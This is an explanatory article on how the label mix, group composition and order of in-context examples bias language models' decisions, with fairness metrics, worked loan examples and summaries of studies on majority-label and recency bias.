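# How the mix of examples in a prompt biases a language model's decisions

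## What are in-context examples, and how can their mix bias a decision?

In-context learning is getting a language model to perform a task by putting solved examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A language model computes how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. If that text consists of several loan applications with their outcomes, followed by one without an outcome, the most likely next word is a verdict on the last applicant. This requires no retraining, so the model's weights, the internal numbers it acquired in training, stay the same.

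Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) published the first full study of the method, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They sorted prompts by the number of solved examples, or demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the model's context window, roughly 10 to 100 for GPT-3. They contrasted these with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights and typically takes thousands of labelled examples or more. They left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

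In-context examples are useful to anyone with little data. But a bank that puts 16 past cases in a prompt has to choose which 16, and that choice determines how many cases are approvals, how many people come from each group, and how many in each group were approved. The model may apply the patterns in that mix to the next applicant.

### From prompt to verdict

A minimal loan prompt looks like this:

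```
Decide whether the bank should grant the loan.
Answer with one word: approve or refuse.

Income 52,000; debts 4,000; group A. Decision: approve
Income 23,000; debts 9,000; group B. Decision: refuse
Income 38,000; debts 6,000; group B. Decision:
```

This prompt has the three parts that Hu, Liu and Du (2024) describe in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*: a task description, the demonstrations and the question. Real studies build similar prompts from database rows, writing each row as a string of features and values. "Group" here stands in for sex, race or an age bracket.

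The model's raw output is a probability for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, turn this into a decision by looking only at the label names, rescaling their probabilities to add up to one, and taking the largest. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.36 and "refuse" 0.24, with the remaining 0.40 scattered over words that are not answers. Then

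p(approve) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.24) = 0.60

and the applicant gets the loan, because with two labels the rule amounts to a threshold of 50%. If a different set of demonstrations lowers the figure to 0.45, the same applicant with the same income and debts goes home without one.

Such shifts can cause wrong decisions even when the model separates good cases from bad ones well. In one prompt that Zhao and colleagues examined, GPT-3 labeled film reviews as positive or negative, and its probabilities for "positive" were generally high. The 50% threshold therefore produced many false positives, while a 68% threshold would have brought accuracy to 94%. One cause of these shifts is majority label bias, the tendency to predict the most common label among the examples in the prompt.

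Researchers cannot always see the model's probabilities. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) takes the verdict from the model's written answer, since many commercial providers expose nothing else. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (Xian, Wan and Zhao, 2025) mentions that researchers can instead sample several answers to the same question or ask the model to state its confidence in words. A single written verdict is less informative than a probability. If a prompt lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 0.90 to 0.55, the written verdict is still "approve", so the prompt's effect is visible only for applicants closer to the threshold.

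### Three properties of a set of demonstrations

The label mix is the share of each label among the demonstrations. The group mix is the share of demonstrations that describe members of each group. The group outcome gap is the difference between two groups in the share of their demonstrations that carry the favourable label. People run these together easily, because a set can look perfectly balanced on labels and on groups and still have a large gap. Take 16 past loan cases:

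| | Approved | Refused | Total | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 75% |
| Group B | 2 | 6 | 8 | 25% |
| Both groups | 8 | 8 | 16 | 50% |

Half the cases are approvals, and half come from each group. Yet the approval rate is 75% in one group and 25% in the other, a group outcome gap of 50 percentage points. Someone who counted the labels and the groups separately would miss this gap.

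Even with both totals balanced, the two groups' approval rates can differ widely. If *a* of the eight approvals go to group A, then 8 − *a* go to group B, and the gap between their approval rates is *a*/8 − (8 − *a*)/8, or (*a* − 4)/4. The gap is zero when each group gets four approvals, 0.5 in the table above, and 1 when group A gets all eight. A large gap can also arise by chance. If eight approvals and eight refusals are randomly assigned to eight people from each group, the gap is at least 0.5 in one direction or the other about 13% of the time.

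Together, the three numbers determine the composition. If *y* is the share of approvals, *g* the share of cases from group A and *d* the gap, then the approval rate is *y* + (1 − *g*)*d* in group A and *y* − *gd* in group B. With *y* = *g* = *d* = 0.5, these formulas give the earlier 75% and 25%. The properties also constrain one another. A set in which every case is an approval has a gap of zero, and the gap is undefined for a set drawn entirely from one group because there is no other group to compare with.

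That matters for reading the experiments, because researchers control different things. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define balanced prompts only by label mix and group mix, with half the examples in each label and half in each group. The lopsided loan set above would also meet that definition. Hu and colleagues use a stricter rule that puts a quarter of the examples in each combination of group and label, which forces the gap to zero. Xu and colleagues, who work with medical images, vary the overall share of positive labels in one experiment and the difference between patient groups in another. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, calls the group outcome gap "base rate parity", which is somewhat confusing because a higher value means less parity.

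A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a population, in one group or in a set of demonstrations. The 75% and 25% might reflect the bank's history with the two groups, or they might result from which 16 files someone happened to pick. Whether these rates should influence the model's next decision depends on which explanation is right and on Bayes' rule, the formula for combining a base rate with the evidence in a particular case.

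### Measuring unequal decisions

So far the numbers describe the prompt. The model's decisions need measures of their own, and two appear throughout this literature. Suppose a model has decided on 20 new applicants, and suppose that it later becomes clear who would have repaid:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Would repay | 5 | 5 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 4 | 3 |
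| Approved, among those who would default | 2 | 0 |
| Approved in all | 6 | 3 |

Statistical parity difference is the difference between the groups in the rate of favourable predictions, whoever deserved them:

|P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)| = |6/10 − 3/10| = 0.30

Equal opportunity difference makes the same comparison only among people who merit the favourable outcome, here those who would repay:

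|P(approved | would repay, group A) − P(approved | would repay, group B)| = |4/5 − 3/5| = 0.20

The ideal value for both is zero. Some papers call statistical parity "demographic parity", and *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) confirms that the terms are synonyms. Several also report an equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between the groups, one in the rate of correct approvals and the other in the rate of mistaken approvals. In the table, the model approved 40% of group A's future defaulters and none of group B's, so the equalized odds difference would be 0.40.

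Equal opportunity difference has the advantage of taking merit into account, but calculating it requires knowing who had merit, and a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Statistical parity difference can be calculated from the decisions alone. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that practitioners and legal frameworks widely rely on this measure when true outcomes aren't recorded, and recommends changes to that practice.

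The measures give different results when the groups differ in their true base rates. Suppose six of ten applicants in group A would repay, and four of ten in group B. A model that makes no mistakes approves exactly those people, so its equal opportunity difference is zero and its statistical parity difference is 0.20. It could reduce the statistical parity difference to zero only by refusing someone who would repay or approving someone who would not. A non-zero statistical parity difference therefore does not by itself prove that a model has made a mistake.

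Li and colleagues report the absolute value of the gap between groups, as in the formulas above, whereas Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, keep the sign, which shows which group is favored. With absolute values, a prompt that turned a 20-point advantage for men into a 20-point advantage for women would appear to have no effect.

### The datasets

Most of the experiments on loans, pay and crime use a few public datasets. Adult holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Compas covers 6,172 criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend, with "no reoffending" as the favourable label. Credit describes 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan in 2005, and the task is to predict who will default on the next payment. Researchers compare the sexes in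 all three, races in Adult and Compas, and age groups in Credit. German Credit, which is also widely used, is a different dataset from the Taiwanese one.

### Bias in the model and bias from the prompt

A model has already learned a lot about men and women, or about race and crime, before anyone writes a prompt. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the Adult task with no demonstrations, so skewed demonstrations could not have biased its predictions. Its rate of "high income" predictions was still 40 percentage points lower for women than for men, and 48 points lower among people who really did earn more than $50,000. Deleting the line that stated each person's sex reduced these gaps to 29 and 27 points. The rest could have come through other columns, such as one that lists people as "husband" or "wife", and some of it reflects the data, since men in Adult do have high incomes more often.

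Newer models show the same pattern. In the tests by Li and colleagues on Adult, the zero-shot statistical parity difference between the sexes was 0.26 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for DeepSeek-v3.2.

This is why a zero-shot baseline is needed. If a prompt with demonstrations yields unequal decisions, the inequality may have been there already, and the demonstrations may have added to it, left it alone or even reduced it. *DecodingTrust* has results that show how misleading a measurement without the baseline can be. The test set contained 200 people from Adult, chosen so that men and women had high incomes equally often, which means that differing base rates cannot excuse a disparity. These are the statistical parity differences between the sexes:

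| Demonstrations in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 32, group outcome gap 0 | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| 32, group outcome gap 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.11 |
| 32, group outcome gap 1 | 0.12 | 0.28 |

In the bottom row, every man in the demonstrations has a high income and every woman a low one. Even with this prompt, the most extreme in the table, GPT-3.5 had a smaller disparity than with no demonstrations (the first row). Without the first row, the GPT-3.5 column would suggest that skewed demonstrations made a nearly fair model unfair. GPT-4's disparity, however, rose from 0.21 with no demonstrations to 0.28 with the most extreme prompt.

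The rows answer different questions. Setting zero-shot against any of the others gives the total effect of adding those demonstrations, which includes whatever the model picks up about the task itself. Setting a gap of 1 against a gap of 0 isolates the effect of the skew, because both prompts have 32 demonstrations. On that comparison the skew hurt both models, by about 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 18 for GPT-4. (The halfway gap of 0.5 made almost no difference to either, and with 200 test cases there is little point in interpreting a change of 0.01.)

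Demonstrations can also create a disparity in a model that had almost none without them. Xu and colleagues asked models to judge from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o predicted malignancy at nearly equal rates for light and dark skin. When given demonstrations with the same malignancy rate for both groups, it predicted malignancy about 10 points more often for dark skin. Gemini 1.5 Pro started with a disparity of about 20 points in the same direction, which shrank modestly as demonstrations were added. Anyone who tested the models only with demonstrations would have seen similar disparities in both, and could not have known that the demonstrations had created one and reduced the other.

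The baseline also has a weakness, because a model can score well on fairness by giving every applicant the same answer. When Liu and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 on German Credit without demonstrations, it rated almost everyone a good risk. Both fairness measures were near zero, and accuracy was close to that of a coin toss. Something similar probably explains a result from Li and colleagues for GPT-4o-mini. Adding 16 randomly chosen demonstrations cut the statistical parity difference between the sexes on Adult from 0.262 to 0.145, but raised the difference between age groups on Credit from 0.018 to 0.100. The zero-shot model's average recall on Credit (the share of each class it identified correctly, averaged across classes) was 0.555, and a model that gives every client the same answer scores 0.5. It predicted "no default" for nearly everyone, so the age groups could differ little until the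 demonstrations led it to predict more defaults.

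## How far does an uneven label mix shift predictions?

The most direct way to measure this is to keep the test cases fixed, vary the share of each label among the demonstrations, and count how often the model predicts each label. Zhao and colleagues did this with a version of GPT-3 that has 2.7 billion weights. The model labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative after reading four demonstrations. Half of the test sentences were positive, so an unbiased model would predict "positive" about half the time. When the demonstrations had an uneven mix of labels, the predictions became heavily uneven and accuracy dropped a lot.

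### Three biases in GPT-3

A prompt with one demonstration has the most uneven label mix possible, because it shows only one label, and it can make the model less accurate than with none. On DBPedia, a dataset of encyclopedia entries sorted into 14 topics, GPT-3's mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one. Zhao and colleagues found that such drops happen because the model often repeats the label of its only example.

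Majority label bias also affects tasks without a fixed list of labels. When GPT-3 completed factual statements such as "Obama was born in", 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, but repeating was correct in only 24.7% of cases.

The order of the demonstrations also affects predictions. When three positive reviews were followed by one negative review, GPT-3 predicted "negative" nearly 90% of the time, even though most of the examples were positive. Zhao and colleagues call this recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt. In the factual task, GPT-3 overused the answers from the first two demonstrations by about 8 percentage points each, the third by 14 and the fourth by 16. Reordering the same four film reviews could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Experiments on the label mix therefore need to test several orders, because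 otherwise an effect of the last label could be mistaken for an effect of the mix.

Common token bias is a preference for words that were frequent in the model's training data. DBPedia has the same number of entries for each topic, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to choose topics whose names were more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67), even without examples in the prompt. So a model usually prefers one label before it has seen any examples, and an uneven mix can strengthen that preference or work against it.

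### A milder result across 197 tasks

Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, varied the label mix on a much wider range of problems. They used 197 tasks with two possible labels each and put eight demonstrations in each prompt. They tested Mistral (7 billion weights) and Llama-2 (7 and 13 billion), each as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow instructions.

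Each prompt had eight demonstrations, four to eight of which carried the same label. Bias barely rose when that label had up to six and grew noticeably only at seven or eight. Performance followed the same pattern. Instruction-tuned models were less sensitive to the imbalance than base models.

Reif and Schwartz measured bias in two ways. BiasScore looks at probabilities. They average the model's probability for each label over a set of held-out cases, giving each true label equal weight, and compare the result with an even split:

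BiasScore = ½ Σ |average probability of label *y* − 1/*n*|

Here *n* is the number of labels, and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives "approve" an average probability of 0.60 and "refuse" 0.40, its BiasScore is ½(0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10.

The relative standard deviation of class-wise accuracy, or RSD, looks at outcomes. It measures how much accuracy differs between cases with different true labels:

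RSD = √[(1/*n*) Σ (accuracy on label *y* − overall accuracy)²] / overall accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 98% of the good loans and 42% of the bad ones correctly, with equally many of each. Its overall accuracy is 70%, and the accuracy on each class is 28 points from that, so the relative standard deviation (RSD) is 0.28/0.70 = 0.40. A model that approves every loan scores 100% on good loans and 0% on bad ones, so its RSD is 1.

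A small bias in probabilities can produce a large bias in outcomes. If a model gives "approve" a probability of 0.55 in every case, its BiasScore is only 0.05, but it approves everyone and its RSD is 1.

### An average that can hide a shift

The result is less reassuring than it looks, because neither measure shows which label the model favours. For each task and uneven level, Reif and Schwartz averaged the results of two prompts, one with the first label in the majority and one with the second. If the model already preferred one label, the two prompts could push its bias in opposite directions, and the changes could cancel out in the average.

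Here is an invented example, in which the model leans towards "approve" even when the demonstrations are balanced:

| Demonstrations | Average probability of "approve" | BiasScore |
|---|---|---|
| 4 approve, 4 refuse | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 6 approve, 2 refuse | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 2 approve, 6 refuse | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The two uneven prompts have an average BiasScore of 0.10, the same as the balanced prompt. But the probability of approval differs by 16 percentage points between the two uneven ones.

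This works for other numbers as well. Let *b* be the model's starting preference, measured as a distance from 0.5, and let *s* be the shift that an uneven mix causes in either direction. The average BiasScore of the two prompts is then

(|*b* + *s*| + |*b* − *s*|) / 2

which equals whichever of *b* and *s* is larger. Now suppose *s* grows steadily as the mix becomes more uneven. The average stays flat for as long as the shift is smaller than the starting preference, and then begins to rise. That is the shape Reif and Schwartz found. Their averages are therefore compatible with models that really do resist moderate imbalance, but also with models whose predictions move a little with every added example. Separate results for each direction would tell the two apart.

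The starting preferences were large enough for this to matter. Across the full set of tasks, Llama-2 models had an RSD of around 0.4 with eight demonstrations, and 0.6 or more with two or none.

### Flat accuracy, shifted predictions

Accuracy can hide a shift too. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to judge another model's answers to questions about videos. The judge read the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, then accepted or rejected the model's answer. They kept the same 200 answers throughout and changed only the four demonstrations in the judge's prompt. Two people also graded the answers, with another language model settling disagreements, and accepted 56.5% of them.

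The accuracies below follow from the error counts that Ahmad and colleagues report:

| Demonstrations that accept the answer | Judge's acceptance rate | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 of 4 (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| 2 of 4 (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

With three accepting demonstrations, the acceptance rate rose by about 30 points, while accuracy stayed between the levels for the two balanced sets. Compared with set B, the judge wrongly accepted 33 more answers and wrongly rejected 29 fewer, so total errors rose by only four. But it caught only 21 of the 87 bad answers, down from 54 with set B. The same happened on a second dataset, where the judge accepted 83% of answers instead of 62% to 66%, and accuracy was again within the range of the balanced sets.

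The prompt with only one accepting demonstration did not cause a comparable shift towards rejecting. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting, so the rejecting demonstrations first had to overcome this lean. However, they did not record the judge's probabilities, which could have confirmed the explanation, and with balanced demonstrations the judge accepted about as many answers as people did.

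The experiment also used only one set of demonstrations for each uneven mix. The set with three acceptances covered a different selection of question types, and each set had one fixed order, so recency bias may have contributed. The experiment is good evidence that demonstrations can change the acceptance rate a lot without changing accuracy, but weaker evidence that the label mix alone caused all 30 points or that the effect only goes one way. Xu and colleagues, who used three random selections and orders of medical images, saw positive predictions rise almost linearly with the share of positive demonstrations.

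### When one label disappears

The largest shifts occur when every demonstration has the same label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested this on six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights. The main task was easy. The models had to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat. With balanced demonstrations, they recognised 51% to 86% of the dogs. With eight demonstrations all labelled "cat", no model recognised more than 12%.

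For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 86% with a balanced prompt, 42% when seven of the eight examples were "cat", and 0% when all eight were. Every test item in this comparison was a dog, so accuracy is also the rate at which the model predicted "dog", and gains on cats can't offset losses on dogs. The drop from 42% to 0% confirms that the last opposing example matters a great deal, as Reif and Schwartz's averages suggested, but the shift was already large at seven out of eight.

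Liu then added two more labels, "bird" and "fish", which makes it possible to compare a change in a label's frequency with its complete removal. These are the average probabilities of "dog" for descriptions of dogs:

| Demonstrations labelled "dog" | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 2 of 8 (balanced) | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| None | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

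In Qwen3-8B, going from two "dog" examples to five added 6 points, while removing the original two took away 41. Frequency had the smallest effect in Llama-3.2-1B, at 3 points. Pythia-1B was the only model where the frequency of a label already present made a large difference, and even there, removing the label had a larger effect.

Position also affected the result: a single correct example among seven misleading ones raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it came last but had no effect when it came first. The 42% for Qwen3-8B may therefore depend partly on where the one differing example was placed.

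One-sided prompts are easy to create by accident when one label is rare. If a bank's files are half approvals and half refusals, a random draw of eight has at least seven with the same label only 7% of the time. If 90% of the files are approvals, the draw has at most one refusal 81% of the time and none 43% of the time. Anyone who draws examples at random to detect something rare, such as fraud, will therefore often get mixes as extreme as those in these experiments.

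### Why clear cases move less

Much of the disagreement between studies could come from differences in how close their models' probabilities already were to the 50% threshold. Zhao and colleagues found that the biases typically shift a model's output probabilities as a whole, which changes a verdict only when its probability was already near that threshold.

Suppose an uneven mix triples the odds of approval, that is, the probability of "approve" divided by the probability of "refuse":

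| Probability of approval before | After | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | still refuse |
| 0.30 | 0.56 | changes to approve |
| 0.45 | 0.71 | changes to approve |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | still approve |

Only applicants whose approval probability started between 0.25 and 0.50 get a different verdict. If a weak model places 40 of 100 applicants in that range, the approval rate rises by 40 points, while the same shift raises it by five points for a better model that places five there. Counting verdicts would make the better model look robust, although its probabilities responded just as strongly.

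The effect of the label mix therefore depends on how much evidence the model gets from the input, which varies with both the task and the model. A review that calls a film wonderful leaves little doubt, whereas a few columns of financial data are much weaker evidence of whether someone will repay a loan. A capable model also extracts more from the same input than a weak one. This would explain why the label mix shifted a small GPT-3 model's predictions so much on film reviews, a task that is easy for better models.

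The explanation has limits. Liu's animal descriptions were clear, and without demonstrations the three models in the four-label test identified at least 80% of the dogs. Yet eight demonstrations with the same label brought accuracy to zero. Demonstrations that leave out a label entirely can apparently outweigh even strong evidence for that label in the case itself.

The studies also differed in whether their prompts included instructions. Zhao and colleagues' film prompt contained only labelled reviews, so the model had to infer the task from them. Reif and Schwartz began each prompt with written instructions. Explaining the labels leaves the model less to infer from the examples, though neither paper tests how much of the difference between their results is due to the instructions.

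### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models and instruction-tuned models are usually less sensitive to the label mix. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, tests this with four demonstrations and a film-review task like Zhao and colleagues'. It finds that the majority label is less strongly associated with the prediction in larger models and after instruction tuning, as measured by Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

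Reif and Schwartz's two measures of label bias gave different results. Across their full set of 279 tasks, larger and instruction-tuned models had a lower RSD, meaning they performed more evenly across labels. But instruction tuning often raised BiasScore, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from an even split, and larger models tended to have a higher BiasScore than smaller ones. Fewer wrong verdicts therefore don't guarantee more neutral probabilities. These results concern label bias from any cause, not just an uneven label mix.

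In Liu's experiment, the accuracy gap between balanced and one-sided prompts was largest in the largest model, Qwen3-8B, at 86 points. This is weak evidence against the trend, because nearly all the models fell to about zero with one-sided prompts. The size of the gap therefore mostly reflects how accurate each model was with balanced prompts, and Qwen3-8B was the most accurate. The experiment does show that a model with 8 billion weights can still lose most of its accuracy when all eight examples have the same label.

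For instruction-tuned models, the effect of uneven labels also depends on the prompt's format. These models normally receive text in a chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. Without the template, Liu's two instruction-tuned models lost 52 to 87 points when all the demonstrations had the same label. With it, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better than it did with balanced demonstrations. Liu attributes the Qwen result to an unpredictable interaction with the template.

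Models of similar size can differ a lot in how far their predictions shift. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, gave five small instruction-tuned models a single demonstration and changed its label. In one task the model had to decide whether a sentence follows from another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"), with about a third of the test cases in each category. They measured the distance between the predicted and true label shares with the same kind of formula as BiasScore. The distance is 0 if the shares match and 0.67 if the model always gives the same answer.

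| Demonstration | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Gemma 2 (9 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.014 |
| Entailment | 0.278 | 0.062 |
| Contradiction | 0.320 | 0.074 |
| Neutral | 0.607 | 0.122 |

One example labeled "neutral" made Llama 3.2 give the same answer almost every time, while Gemma 2 moved by about 11 points. Mistral 7B's performance did not change significantly, whichever label its example had. Dikaios and colleagues published the predicted shares only for models whose performance had changed, so Mistral's predictions may have shifted without a significant change in performance, as happened with the judge in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment.

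### From a few demonstrations to a thousand

More demonstrations help at first. In Reif and Schwartz's tests of Llama-2, RSD fell substantially between two and eight demonstrations, then hardly changed between eight and 16. In Dikaios and colleagues' study, Phi-4-mini gave the same answer every time on the three-label task with up to five demonstrations, but performed about as well as Gemma 2 with ten or more.

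Adding more demonstrations does not by itself remove the bias. Zhao and colleagues still found large differences between prompts with 16 demonstrations. When Liu doubled the number of identical labels in Pythia-1B's prompt from eight to 16, accuracy stayed at 0%. The bias can also depend heavily on which examples are chosen. Reif and Schwartz gave the base version of Llama-2 7B five different sets of eight demonstrations for each task. The least biased set for each task gave an average RSD of 0.35, and the most biased gave 1.10. These averages are extremes, because the sets were picked after their bias was measured.

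Newer models can read hundreds of examples at once. In *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models between 128 and 1,024 demonstrations of judging whether a reasoning step is correct. Between 66% and 95% of the demonstrations were correct steps. In one version of the task, which involves tracking the positions of objects, about 77% of both the demonstrations and the 462 test cases were correct steps, so a model could match the true share of correct steps by following the mix in its prompt.

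The shares of steps judged correct follow from Mo and colleagues' figures for each class:

| Model | Steps judged correct | Accuracy | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50% | 51% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66% | 76% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89% | 85% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 77% | 0% |

After reading 512 examples, Llama-3.1-8B approved every step, which gave it 77% accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy of the four models but missed 62 of the 104 mistakes, many more than the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. A separate prediction program caught 93 of the 104 using the same examples and Qwen3.5-27B's internal representation of each step, so the information needed to catch most of them was available.

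Mo and colleagues also report balanced accuracy (average recall), on which a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Averaged over all five versions of the task, the three Qwen models scored 55%, 64% and 71% in order of size, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 50%.

The label mix may not explain all of this. Mo and colleagues did not test balanced prompts on the same task, so some of these models may tend to answer "correct" whatever the mix. One result also goes against the pattern. In a version of the task about sorting words, 82% of the 512 demonstrations were correct steps, but Qwen3.5-9B judged every test step incorrect, which a bias toward the majority label cannot explain.

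Few experiments on models from 2025 and 2026 vary the label mix, and those that do mostly use small models. Research on larger models often controls for the label mix rather than measuring its effect. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) covers models with up to 235 billion weights and prompts with up to 32 demonstrations, but balances the labels wherever possible to keep their frequency from affecting the results.

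The evidence has an even larger gap for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Liu, Dikaios and colleagues, and Ahmad and colleagues all read the verdict directly from the probabilities of the possible answers. Mo and colleagues did the same and switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode. These experiments don't show whether written reasoning directs a model's attention to the case itself and weakens the effect of the majority label, or produces arguments for the answer the examples already favour.

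## When is following the examples' base rate a mistake?

A model that shifts towards the majority label is not always making an error. If most of a lender's past applicants defaulted, the next one is more likely to default too, and a good decision takes that into account. Bayes' rule gives the right size for the effect:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds compare the chances of repayment and default before anyone reads the file, so they come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the file, which here means how much more common that income and those debts are among people who repay than among people who default.

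Suppose a high-risk lender knows that 25% of its applicants would repay. One applicant's file has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which is weak evidence in their favour. The prior odds are 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so

posterior odds = 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5

and the probability of repayment is 0.5/(1 + 0.5), or 33%. The lender refuses. Now suppose a model takes its base rate from a prompt in which half the applicants repaid. It starts from odds of 1 and arrives at 1.5, a probability of 60%, and it approves the same file.

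Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the prompt adds ln 3, about 1.10, to every applicant's log-odds. With a base rate of 25%, an applicant passes the 50% threshold only if their likelihood ratio is above 3. With a base rate of 50%, the ratio only has to be above 1. The prompt therefore changes the verdict for every applicant whose likelihood ratio is between 1 and 3.

### Where the examples came from

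Whether 33% or 60% is the better answer depends on how the examples were chosen. Suppose the prompt has 16 examples, and eight of the applicants repaid. If a clerk drew the cases at random from recent applications, they are evidence that repayment is more common than the lender believed, because a population with a 25% repayment rate would produce eight or more repaid loans out of 16 only about 3% of the time. But if the clerk deliberately took eight of each so that the model would see both outcomes, the share would have been 50% in any population, so it carries no information about the base rate. The examples look the same in both cases, so unless the prompt explains how they were selected, nothing in it shows which answer is right.

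Even a random draw has to compete with what the lender already knew. A standard method treats prior knowledge as a number of earlier cases. If *a* earlier applicants repaid and *b* defaulted, and *k* of the *n* demonstrations show repayment, the estimated base rate is

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Someone who knows almost nothing about the base rate can start with one imaginary case of each kind. Adding the 16 examples, 8 of them repaid, gives an estimate of (1 + 8)/(2 + 16), or 50%. A lender who starts with 100 earlier cases, 25 of them repaid, gets (25 + 8)/(100 + 16), or 28%. For this lender, the increase from 25% to 28% raises the applicant's probability of repayment from 33% to 37%, which doesn't change the verdict.

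A model can go wrong by following a mix of examples that someone chose for a reason other than matching the real base rate, or by giving a handful of cases too much weight. It can also use the correct base rate but neglect the evidence in the case it is judging. Llama-3.1-8B may have done this in Mo and colleagues' test, when it approved every reasoning step. Approving everything would be the best policy for a judge that couldn't tell good steps from bad ones, but Qwen3.5-9B caught most of the incorrect steps with the same examples, so the steps contained usable evidence.

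### Coin flips, shown and described

Comparing a model with Bayes' rule is hard on film reviews, because nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio of a review. Coin flips avoid this problem because the model has no case to read and only has to estimate a base rate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models the start of a sentence, such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and rescaled the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" to add up to one. They tested small open models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families, along with instruction-tuned versions, and used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, to test whether size had an effect.

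With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. The researchers then added a sentence stating how often the coin landed on heads. The base models mostly kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the stated figure was 0% or 100%.

Showing the model flips worked better than describing the coin. Just three flips brought its predictions noticeably closer to the coin's true bias, and more flips helped further, although a gap remained after 100. Larger models did no better, and in the Pythia family, the version with 12 billion weights was mostly further from the right answer than the smaller ones.

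Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update broadly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and that most of their error comes from the initial preference for heads. One of their own measurements qualifies this. For a coin with a fixed bias, Bayes' rule gives every flip the same weight. To find out how models weigh flips, the researchers used a sequence of 100 in which the coin landed on heads 75% of the time in the first half and 25% in the second. They then fitted a running count in which each new flip first shrinks the old counts by a factor γ:

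new count of heads = γ × old count of heads + 1 if the flip was heads

The count of tails works the same way. If γ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. If γ is lower, older flips count for less, and in a long sequence the latest flip has a share of 1 − γ of the total weight. The best fit for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.88, which gives the last flip 12% of the weight. For its instruction-tuned version it was 0.47, so the last flip counts for more than all the earlier ones combined. Instruction tuning also lowered γ in Gemma-2-2B but raised it from 0.69 to 0.91 in Mistral 7B. Some discounting of old flips is sensible when a coin changes halfway through, but a model that bases half its estimate on one flip shows a bias very like the recency bias that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

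Following the flips is right when predicting a coin, because they come from the coin and are the only evidence about it. The experiment therefore suggests that majority label bias may be the same useful updating, applied where it causes errors because someone has picked the examples by hand.

### Stating the base rate in words

A prompt can also state the base rate directly instead of conveying it through the label mix, for instance with the sentence "20% of applicants repay." The model then doesn't have to estimate the rate from the examples or infer how they were selected, so Bayes' rule determines how much the stated rate should change its answer.

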